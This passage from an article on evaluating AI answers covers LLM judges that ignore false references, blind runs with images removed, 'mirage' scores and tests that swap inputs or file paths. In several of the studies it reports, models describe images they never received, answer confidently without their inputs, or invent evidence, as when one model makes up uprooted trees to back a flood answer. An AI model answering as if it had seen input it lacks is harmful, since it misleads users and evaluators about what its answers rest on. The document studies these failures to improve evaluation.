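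Li and colleagues counted these cases as GPT-3.5's errors, but some of its verdicts may have been correct for the extract it was given. A person who had read the rest of the page could call a claim supported even if the supporting sentence was missing from the extract. The 26.8% is a share of the disagreements, not of all human labels, so it doesn't measure how often people would change their labels if they saw only the extract.

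### Checking support takes longer

Kamalloo and colleagues asked their annotators whether each answer was informative, meaning useful to the user, and whether the cited passages supported it. The second question took three to five times as long because the annotators had to read every cited passage carefully.

If checking an answer for informativeness takes one minute, checking it for both informativeness and support takes four to six. In the time needed to check 1,000 answers for informativeness alone, annotators could check about 170 to 250 for both. Kamalloo and colleagues faced this limit. Their four annotators worked for about 1,400 hours in total and checked all 4,532 answers for informativeness, but only 1,911 of them for support.

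Without the second check, the annotators would have missed many unsupported answers. In the test portion of the dataset, they rated 90% of answers informative but only 71% supported. Some of the gap comes from the criteria, because an answer counted as informative if at least one sentence was informative, but counted as supported only if every sentence was supported.

Still, many answers were informative but unsupported. The annotators checked 1,157 answers in this part for support and found 331 unsupported. They rated only 139 of the part's answers uninformative, so at least 192 of the unsupported answers, or 17% of the 1,157, were informative.

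Kamalloo and colleagues intended informativeness to include accuracy, but it is not quite the same as correctness. With a short answer and an answer key, checking correctness may take only seconds, and the difference in checking time could be greater.

### LLM judges have the same weakness

An LLM judge costs far less than an expert and doesn't get tired, but it also has knowledge of its own. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 LLM judges would grade by the reference rather than by that knowledge. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a false one. If the correct answer was the footballer Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another person, or even "Paris".

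A judge that followed its instructions would now accept the false answer, because it matched the new reference, and reject the true one. The table shows how often some of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was the same kind of thing as the true one.

| Judge | Correct reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
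| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Half of the answers matched the false reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. But Llama scored 36.2%, which is too low for that to be its only failure. Even if it rejected every matching answer, it must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that contradicted the reference. Those answers were true, but Llama was supposed to grade them against the reference and mark them wrong. An expert who accepts a true answer that the input does not support makes a similar mistake.

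Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges' own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy. They took questions that a judge answered differently from the correct reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

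GPT-5 did much better than the older GPT-4o, although its accuracy fell by about 12 points in the hardest setting, where the false references were a different kind of thing from the true ones. A newer or better-trained judge may therefore have little of this weakness, but an evaluator would need to test for it. The experiment also used reference answers rather than documents or images, so a judge that follows a false reference might still fail to notice that a document leaves something out.

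LLM judges can also miss bad reasoning when the numbers are correct. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound engineering solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each, without changing any of the numbers. Four LLM judges flagged at most about a third of the altered steps as errors.

### What improves when graders see what the model saw

The simplest remedy for mismatched inputs is to show graders exactly what the model received. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They replaced the right image with a black or unrelated one and counted how often a model answered as if it had the right image. They call such a response a *mirage*, following Asadi and colleagues.

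Ahmed and colleagues compared human labels for 420 responses from five versions of one model with the labels of two automated judges. Two people labelled the responses, and a third settled their disagreements. They saw the question, the response and every image the model had received. One judge, GPT-5.5, received the question, the response and a short caption of each image. The other, a smaller model, received only the response.

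The sample deliberately included many responses on which the automated judges disagreed, so Ahmed and colleagues reweighted the results to represent the full set. People labelled 24.6% of responses as mirages, while the judge with captions labelled 39.0% and the judge that saw only the response labelled 49.0%. The approximate counts per 1,000 responses are as follows.

| | Judge with captions | Judge that saw only the response |
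|---|---|---|
| Called a mirage by the judge | 390 | 490 |
| People agreed | 236 | 237 |
| People disagreed | 154 | 253 |
| Mirages the judge missed | 10 | 9 |

Both judges found nearly all the responses that people called mirages, but the judge that had some information about the images raised about 100 fewer false alarms per 1,000. Without the image, a judge cannot tell whether the model has invented a picture or accurately described the wrong one.

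The comparison does not show how much of this improvement came from seeing the input, because the judges were different models with different instructions. The response-only judge had instructions written for tests with no image, and it often failed to credit responses that identified the image as unrelated to the question. No people graded the responses without the images, so the study does not show how much human graders gain from seeing them.

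People saw the images while GPT-5.5 read captions, but the comparison doesn't show that people were better for that reason. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the images on a larger set of responses, it changed only about 2% of its verdicts. Much of its disagreement with people came from a difference in rules. GPT-5.5 counted some empty or garbled responses as mirages, while people put them in a separate category. When the researchers counted these responses as mirages in the human labels too, agreement between GPT-5.5 and the people (kappa) rose from 0.628 to 0.837.

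Some responses are hard to grade even when graders see the same input as the model. The first two people disagreed on 13 of 140 responses to black images, but on 46 of 140 responses to a wrong image of the right kind, such as a different patient's X-ray. Any description of a black image is invented, but with a similar X-ray, a grader has to work out whether the response fits the X-ray the model saw or only the one the question was about.

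### What experts catch when asked

Experts do catch many flaws when evaluators ask them about the reasoning. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, then separately judged the model's image descriptions, medical knowledge and reasoning.

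GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they could not look anything up. But the physicians found flaws in its explanations for 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169. That leaves 109 correct answers without a flaw, or 53% of all the questions. The most common flaws were in describing the image, which affected 27.2% of the correct answers.

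The physicians found these flaws even though they could see the official answers, so knowing the answers did not make them accept everything. The official explanations may also have helped them spot mistakes.

An input can support an answer even when the model misreads part of that input. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles came from the same disease. The image could still have been enough to establish the diagnosis.

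Jin and colleagues also found that the specialties in which physicians answered more questions correctly were those in which they found more hidden flaws. The rank correlation was 0.917. Rank correlation compares two orderings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 9 and no ties, a value of 0.917 means that the squared rank differences add up to 10. The sum would average 120 if the two orderings were unrelated, and would be 240 if one were the reverse of the other. The two orderings are therefore very similar, and chance would rarely produce such a close match.

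Better physicians may find more flaws, because any physician can check the final choice against an official answer, but noticing a misread image takes skill. However, each specialty had only one physician, so the data cannot separate the effect of the physician from that of the specialty. GPT-4V may have made more mistakes in some fields than in others, or some physicians may have taken more care over both tasks. Cardiology and neurology also had only 13 questions each, so a single question changed a physician's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

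The nine physicians' ratings show that doctors can find many flaws behind correct answers, but they don't establish the exact rate. One physician found no flaws, so the true rate could be higher than 35.5%. It could also be lower, because a stricter physician could have counted trivial omissions. When Jin and colleagues had the 34 internal medicine questions rated a second time, agreement between the two ratings (kappa) was 0.698 for reasoning but only 0.470 for image descriptions, where most of the flaws were.

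Other studies show that experts can be demanding graders. Before using their engineering problems to test models, Gull and colleagues asked experts to review the worked solutions, and secretly included some with errors. Each expert solved one version of every problem by hand before seeing the solution, and the experts rejected the faulty solutions in all 60 reviews. A majority also rejected 15 problem templates that a panel of LLM judges had passed. In the TREC competition, people working from scratch chose "no support" for 35% of sentences, about twice as often as GPT-4o.

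*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected correct and flawed solutions in five areas, including medicine, mathematics and programming. On some of the tasks, experts were better at finding flaws than the best models tested. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence of what experts can do than of whether they still have an advantage.

Even experts who are looking for flaws can miss them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique. Three developers screened each task in SWE-bench Verified for serious problems, but OpenAI's later audit found 82 flawed tasks.

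## How much do models score when the deciding input is taken away?

An evaluator can look for unsupported answers that graders miss by asking the model the same questions with the deciding input removed. Any answer it still gets right can't have come from that input. On several widely used tests with images, leading models keep well over half of their score without the images. Some of the remaining score comes from lucky guesses, and it also depends on how the evaluator words the prompt and counts refusals.

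### How to do a blind run

The evaluator gives the model the full test, then repeats it without the deciding input. Everything else should stay the same, including the questions, the answer options, the model's settings and the scoring rules.

The evaluator first has to decide what to remove. Suppose a question comes with an X-ray and a patient history, and the history alone establishes the diagnosis. Removing only the X-ray does not make the run blind, because the model can still work out the answer from the history.

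Evaluators also choose how to word the prompt. Asadi and colleagues left their prompts unchanged, so they still told the models to answer from an image and choose exactly one option. An evaluator can instead say that the image is missing and ask for a best guess, or invite the model to decline. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) told their model not to guess if it lacked the information to answer.

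The evaluator also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 four-option questions and correctly answers 10 of the other 20. If refusals count as wrong, its blind accuracy is 10%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. On the questions it answered, its accuracy is 50%. If the prompt had required an answer to every question and the model had guessed at random on the 80 it refused, it would have scored about 30%. Evaluators should therefore publish separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

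### Partial-input baselines

Language researchers were running similar tests by 2018, many of them on *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. If the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is false, but nobody could know that from the hypothesis alone.

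But paid workers wrote the hypotheses, and they tended to use certain words in false ones. A model could learn these habits. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) cites a 2018 result on SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 35 percentage points higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

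The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) reports a 2018 finding by Kaushik and Lipton that reading comprehension models given only part of the input could beat the leading models on several datasets.

These tests train a model from scratch, whereas most blind runs today use an existing model without further training. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure for the older method in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers cut the same part out of every training and test example, train a model on what remains, and then test it. The result shows what a model could learn from the patterns in a dataset. A modern blind run can miss patterns that the model never learned, but it can pick up answers that the model remembers. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions is a recent example of the older method.

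### Medical questions without their images

Gu and colleagues ran blind tests on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from JAMA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
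| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 answered only 42 fewer JAMA questions correctly without the images. This doesn't necessarily mean it did anything wrong, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most of the JAMA questions could be solved from the text. The images were therefore often not the deciding input, and a high JAMA score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images, even if every answer is well supported.

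The NEJM questions are more mixed, which an average over the whole benchmark can hide. On the 175 that clinicians had picked out as needing the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 37.7% without it. If all 175 are among the 743 in the table, its accuracy on the other 568 fell only from about 85% to 77%. The 175 would then account for half of the correct answers that GPT-5 lost, though they make up less than a quarter of the questions.

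Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well as GPT-5 on the 175 questions without the images, and o4-mini scored 33.7%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. It also scored lowest of the five with the images, at 46.3%, so a model that handles a missing image well does not necessarily read images well.

### Correcting for guessing

The earlier estimate that GPT-5 identified the answer to about 22% of the 175 questions, and guessed on the rest, is an example of the usual correction for guessing. For a blind accuracy of b and k options per question, the share identified, s, is:

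s = (b − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing matters most when an evaluator compares scores with and without the input. GPT-5's uncorrected accuracy without the images is 57% of its accuracy with them. After the correction, it scores 58% with the images and 22% without them, so the ratio falls to 38%. The uncorrected figures make GPT-5 look much less dependent on the images than it was.

The formula assumes that a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, so it fails when a model refuses often. GPT-4o refused often, and the formula gives it about −21%, which is impossible for a share of questions.

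### Phantom-0 and mirage scores

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models notice that an image is missing. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, all without images. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The questions have no correct answers, so the test measures abstention rather than accuracy. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

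On average, the models did neither in more than 60% of their replies. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most of the models answered confidently 90–100% of the time. Evaluators often include such instructions because they can improve scores when the images are present, but the instructions also seem to make models less likely to report that an image is missing.

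In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six established benchmarks. They calculated a *mirage score* for each model and benchmark by dividing the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

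Mirage scores include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, which is also a mirage score of 71%. Correcting both accuracies for guessing lowers it to 57%, so guessing explains only part of the result.

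### When the prompt tells the model to guess

Evaluators often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with simply leaving out the image. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

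Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it has an image, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its choice, which might have affected its answers in some other way.

An evaluator who only asks models to guess will underestimate how many questions they can answer without the images. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher without the images when the prompt named the benchmark, perhaps because the name helped it recall the questions or their usual patterns. It would be safer to try several wordings and publish the result of each.

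### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for removing the questions responsible for high blind accuracy. The evaluator runs every model in a comparison without the images, deletes each question that at least one model got right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

B-Clean cannot distinguish a flawed question from one that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, each question would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving, because B-Clean keeps only the questions that all the models get wrong. It would delete the other 49% even if every question were sound. With ten such models, it would delete 89%.

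Asadi and colleagues do not make the calculations in the last two rows of this table, which follow from the counts of correct answers they report for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Options per question | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deleted | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Expected deletions if the models' blind successes were independent | 79% | 82% | 85% |
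| Estimated number deleted only because of lucky guesses | 229 | 490 | 587 |

On MicroVQA, the three models got 456, 468 and 335 questions right without the images. If their successes were independent, all three would miss 21% of the questions (0.562 × 0.551 × 0.679), and the method would delete the other 79%. It actually deleted 77%. If the models had known the answers to as many of the same questions as their scores allow, and guessed on the rest, it would have deleted about 65%.

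On MicroVQA, one model's success on a question without the image barely predicts whether another model will also succeed. If obvious giveaways in the questions were the main cause, the models should have succeeded on the same ones much more often. Many of the deletions must be due to luck and to knowledge or habits peculiar to each model. Luck can't account for all of them, because all three models scored above 20%. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks, where shared cues or memories probably played a larger part.

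The last row estimates how many questions were removed by lucky guesses. A five-option question has a 51.2% chance of surviving if all three models can only guess the answer. That 240 MicroVQA questions survived suggests that there were originally about 469 of this kind, and that lucky guesses removed the other 229. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the models guess evenly and independently.

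B-Clean also makes the remaining questions unrepresentative. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA set but only 15.4% on the cleaned set, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaned set contains only questions that GPT-5.1 had already answered incorrectly without the images, so the low score doesn't show that it can't read microscope images at all. If it had ignored every image and repeated its blind answers, it would have scored 0%.

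Under simple assumptions, this selection effect could halve GPT-5.1's score without any change in its ability to read images. Suppose the model gets the right answer from the image on a fraction r of questions and repeats its blind answer on the rest. If its blind accuracy is b, it would score r + (1 − r)b on the full set and r on the cleaned set, where all its blind answers are wrong. With b at 43.8% and a full-set score of 61.5%, r is about 31%.

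The rest of the fall, from 31% to 15.4%, suggests that the MicroVQA questions left after cleaning were also unusually hard. For the other two cleaned benchmarks, the same calculation predicts 39% on MedXpertQA-MM, where GPT-5.1 scored 41.1%, and 54% on MMMU-Pro, where it scored 67.1%.

Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on a cleaned benchmark are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even those comparisons can be unreliable. Cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. But after cleaning, they were only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, so chance could easily have decided the order. The disappearance of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro is better evidence that cleaning changed how the two models compare.

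### Repeating the blind run

A less drastic filter is to delete only the questions that every model answers correctly without the images. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applied this filter to a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions that use charts, diagrams and other images. Without the images, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 51.5%, compared with 25.9% for random guessing. Removing the 497 questions that all five got right without images lowered their average score with images from 66.8% to 62.8% and left their ranking unchanged.

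A question would rarely get on this list by luck, since five random guesses among four options are all correct about one time in a thousand. But the filter keeps any question that only four of the five models can answer blind.

A better filter would run each model blind several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and delete a question only if a model nearly always gets it right. With five options and five runs, a random guesser has a 0.7% chance of being right at least four times. With three random guessers, about 2% of sound questions would be deleted, instead of 49%. On a benchmark the size of MicroVQA, that is about 21 questions instead of 508.

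Shuffling the options is necessary because a model that always picks option B would otherwise repeat the same lucky guess in every run. But shuffling does not help if the model favours a particular answer wherever it appears in the list. In one example from Gu and colleagues, three models correctly diagnosed dermatomyositis without the image, while o3 diagnosed endocarditis. All four chose the same disease again after the options were shuffled. Repeating an answer therefore does not show that a model had a good reason for it.

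An evaluator can use a model's wrong answers to estimate how many of its consistent correct answers were luck. If a model consistently picks an arbitrary option on each five-option question, it should get about four questions wrong for every one it gets right. The evaluator can therefore count the questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and divide by four. The estimate will be too high if misleading cues caused some of those wrong answers.

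Repeated runs also show how much scores vary by chance. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options once, GPT-5's accuracy on the 175 questions without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a loss of ten correct answers. They suggest the models partly relied on the options' positions. But with the images, the same shuffle raised GPT-5's score by eight correct answers, which they attribute partly to random variation. A single shuffle is not enough to distinguish reliance on position from random variation.

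Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but the remaining questions are still ones the models tend to get wrong without the deciding input, so scores on them will understate how well the models do on the full test.

### A benchmark with a low blind score

Blind accuracy is sometimes low. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues released a benchmark of 522 questions about things that people infer from images and videos without special training, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, so it kept only 12% of its accuracy.

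GPT-6 Astra tried every question three times in the blind run. It got 67 right at least once, but only 4 right all three times. Most of the successes seem to be guesses between two possibilities. For example, when asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat, the model correctly answered "behind" on its first attempt and changed its answer on the next two. Three random guesses on each of 77 such questions would get about 67 right at least once and about 10 right all three times.

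A few questions contained part of the answer. One was about what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that it was a flash flood and invented uprooted trees and exposed roots as evidence.

The blind score may have been low partly because the model had to write its own answers, so it could not eliminate options, and partly because most answers depend on details of a particular scene. Guo and colleagues did not test which feature mattered more. The instruction not to guess may also have lowered the score, so the score is not directly comparable with the results of Asadi and colleagues, whose prompts for multiple-choice questions required an answer. A second blind run that required an answer would show how much difference the instruction made.

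An evaluator also has to watch for questions where abstaining is correct. In one of the 522, the picture shows a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that its cause cannot be determined. A blind model that declined to answer because it had no picture might be marked correct.

### Models can use an input that they could do without

A model that scores well without the deciding input may still use that input when given it. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on language inference with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. It got 70% of SNLI examples right from the hypothesis alone and 91% when it also had the premise.

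They took examples that a simpler model, or one that saw only part of the input, had answered correctly. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different answer became correct. In the ox example, the girl now rode the ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that ignored the premise would have given its old answer, which was now wrong.

RoBERTa answered about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly, so it must often have used the premise. It got only 42% right when the edit changed the answer from "neither" to "true". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring important context, but doesn't prove that it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of LLM judges that look for errors in the work of AI agents, also distinguishes between a cue existing and a model using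 it.

Dang and colleagues compared models' answers to the same questions with and without the image. In 42% of the cases where a model was wrong with the image, it had given the same wrong answer without it. The researchers take this as a sign that models often rely on prior expectations and disregard the image.

Some of those matches are coincidences. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so if models spread their mistakes evenly, up to a third of their wrong answers would match by chance. A model could also choose the same plausible wrong option without the image and again after using it. The 42% is therefore an upper estimate of how often models ignored the image and kept their blind answer on questions they got wrong. It does not cover their correct answers, some of which may also have been blind answers that the image did not change.

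### A low blind score can hide other shortcuts

A model that fails without the input may still use the input badly. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a two-part code to language inference examples, with one part in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. The code revealed the answer only when the two parts were combined, so a model that saw both sentences could get a perfect score without understanding either, even though it could do no better than chance with only one.

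A milder version of the problem appears in real data. A model that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of each premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain of about 15% of the examples the model had missed. In one of these, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis says he is crying. The model correctly answered "false" from the hypothesis and the word "camera". It had seen similar training examples in which a child near a camera was not crying, probably because people tend to smile for photographs.

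The same could happen with medical images. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine prints a label in the corner of every image. Without the X-rays, a model might do no better than chance at telling who has pneumonia, but it could do well with them by reading the label instead of examining the lungs.

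## Does the answer change when the input changes?

In a blind run, a model may behave differently than it would if it had an X-ray and ignored it. A swapped-input test avoids this problem by giving the model an X-ray from a different patient, for whom a different answer is correct. If the model answers from memory or habit, it will be wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger ran this kind of test on RoBERTa by giving it rewritten premises.

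### How to swap an input

Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, and the question is how much notice the tenant must give. The evaluator changes 60 to 45 and leaves the rest of the lease alone. An expert who has not seen the model's answers then confirms that 45 days is now correct. The evaluator asks the question again and counts three kinds of answer:

- The new answer, 45 days, follows the edited lease.
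- The old answer, 60 days, suggests that the model ignored the edit, or noticed it and did not believe it.
- Any other answer suggests that the model misread the lease or got confused.

An ordinary accuracy score lumps the last two together as errors, though only the old answer points to memory or habit.

The expert has to check whether an edited document supports the new answer and whether it supports only that answer, as in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025). A lease that says 45 days in one clause and "two months" in another passes the first check but fails the second.

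Some researchers tightly control how they edit the input. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) pairs a question about the capital of France with a document that says it is Paris, one that says it is Tokyo, or one that states an unrelated fact. All the documents for a question contain the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), so length cannot explain a change in the answer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses two copies of a passage that are identical except for one invented value. A model that gives the right value for each copy must have got it from the passage, because it could not have learned either value in training.

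The evaluator also has to check that an edit changes the correct answer. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication. About 20% of its questions kept the old answer by coincidence, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. Most models therefore scored nearly 20% when they had no way of knowing the new rule. Without those questions, no model scored above 0.4%. O'Brien and colleagues kept them in the main results, partly because a model might otherwise learn that the ordinary answer is never right.

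### Opposite pairs

An evaluator can build the swap into the test by using each question with two inputs that have opposite correct answers. For example, the question might be whether the cup is to the left of the bowl, with one photograph in which it is and another in which it isn't.

A model that ignores the photographs and answers by a fixed rule gives the same answer both times. The correct answer is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, so the model always gets one right and never both. Its accuracy is therefore 50%.

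Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, tested models on 48 such pairs, choosing the photographs without looking at any model's answers. When they replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, five models scored exactly 50% and got no pair fully right. As Ma and colleagues point out, this follows from the pairing itself, so it confirms that the test works, but we learn nothing new about the models from it.

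The results with the real photographs are more informative. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two. If A is the accuracy on single questions and B is the share of pairs with both right, the share with exactly one right is 2(A − B). In these pairs, the model gave the same answer to both photographs.

| Model | Single questions right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
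|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.7% | 72.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5% | 67.2% | 28.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | 65.1% | 29.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 76.0% | 8.3% |

In 60% of pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer to two photographs that required different ones, so its 65.6% score may not reflect even a modest ability to judge positions. It may still have used the photographs in some of those pairs, since a model can use a photograph and still misjudge it.

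Scoring by pairs does not remove luck completely. A model that tossed a coin for each photograph would get both right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time. The "both wrong" column therefore gives a rough idea of how many full successes were lucky, which for LLaVA could be about half.

### Swapping medical images

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions whose answers depended closely on the image. Each new image matched an option that had been wrong, so that option became the right answer. The text stayed the same.

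| Model | Original image | Replacement image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on memorized pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the images. They also concede that the new images may have been harder to read.

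Ignoring the images cannot explain most of GPT-5's fall. Suppose its blind accuracy on these 40 questions was 37.7%, as it was on the 175 image-dependent ones. Then, by the formula r + (1 − r)b from the previous section, it must have got the answer from the original images about 73% of the time to score 83.3%. If it had got the answer from the new images as often, it would have scored at least 73%, even if all its other answers were wrong. It scored 51.7%, so on this assumption it was worse at getting the answer from the new images than from the original ones.

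That fits both explanations. GPT-5 may have seen the original images in training, along with their diagnoses. A blind run would not detect this kind of memory, because the model has to see an image to recognise it. Alternatively, the new images may have been less typical of the disease, or a poor fit with the symptoms described in the text.

GPT-4o's improvement suggests that the new images were not harder for every model, but it was only two questions in 40, and GPT-4o's accuracy was already low. The accuracies also do not show how many wrong answers repeated the old diagnosis, which would be the clearest sign that a model was answering from memory.

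A different design could separate the two explanations. If the replacement images came from other questions in the same set, each image would appear once with its own question and once with another. The images in both halves of the test would then be equally familiar and, on average, equally hard. A fall in accuracy would have to come from how the model combined the image with the text.

### Replacing file names

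Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, tested models on finding the file a developer should change to fix a bug. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training for this task. It received a bug report and scored 100 candidate files. Its input for each file was the path (folders and file name) and up to the first 50 lines.

On 300 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same larger benchmark as SWE-bench Verified, the model ranked a correct file first 62.3% of the time. This fell to 42.0% when Chen and colleagues replaced the file paths with plausible ones from unrelated projects, and to 46.7% when they used meaningless codes instead.

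Unlike the usual swap, this experiment keeps the correct file the same, so a model that relied on the code would keep its answer. But a developer can also tell what a file is for from a path such as `auth/login.py`, and Chen and colleagues call such names legitimate evidence. Losing them could make the task harder even for a model that remembered nothing about the project.

A second version of the model helps show how much of the drop was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues trained it the same way but shuffled the paths in half of the training examples. In a separate comparison, false paths lowered the original version's score by 21.8 percentage points and the new version's by only 4.9, and the new version did at least as well with the real paths. The opening lines of code evidently contained enough information to make up for most of what the paths provided, but the original version had learned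 to rely on the paths.

They also swapped the paths of just two files, the correct one and another. In cases the original version had got right, its first choice moved to the wrong file 63–80% of the time, depending on how they picked the other file. For the version trained on shuffled paths, this happened 1–19% of the time.

A model can rely on names without remembering the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, where 384 of the 500 bugs had been in the model's extra training, false paths lowered its score by 17.9 points on those bugs and 14.2 on the other 116. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the results don't clearly show that memory of the training bugs caused the drop. This comparison cannot detect what the model remembered from its earlier training on internet text.

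Real name changes lowered accuracy much less. Chen and colleagues took 862 bugs from another benchmark and showed the correct file for each under the earliest name that file had in its project's history. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points, perhaps because most old names still described what the file did.

When models could search the project and open whole files, the effect of the paths varied widely. On 193 bugs, gpt-6.1-sol found a correct file 188 times, whether it saw real paths or meaningless codes in their place. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 142 to 92 with the codes. Agentless, a system that used GPT-4o and narrowed down the folders before reading any code, fell from 135 to zero.

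The names were therefore not essential for a strong model with access to the code. But gpt-6.1-sol's steady score does not rule out memory, because the code itself was unchanged and a model that remembered a fix could still search for the function to edit.

These experiments show that some models depend heavily on file names, but they do not show how much of the 20-point drop came from memory. If the experiments were repeated on projects newer than the models and the drop were just as large, memory of the projects could not be the main cause.

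### Documents about invented events

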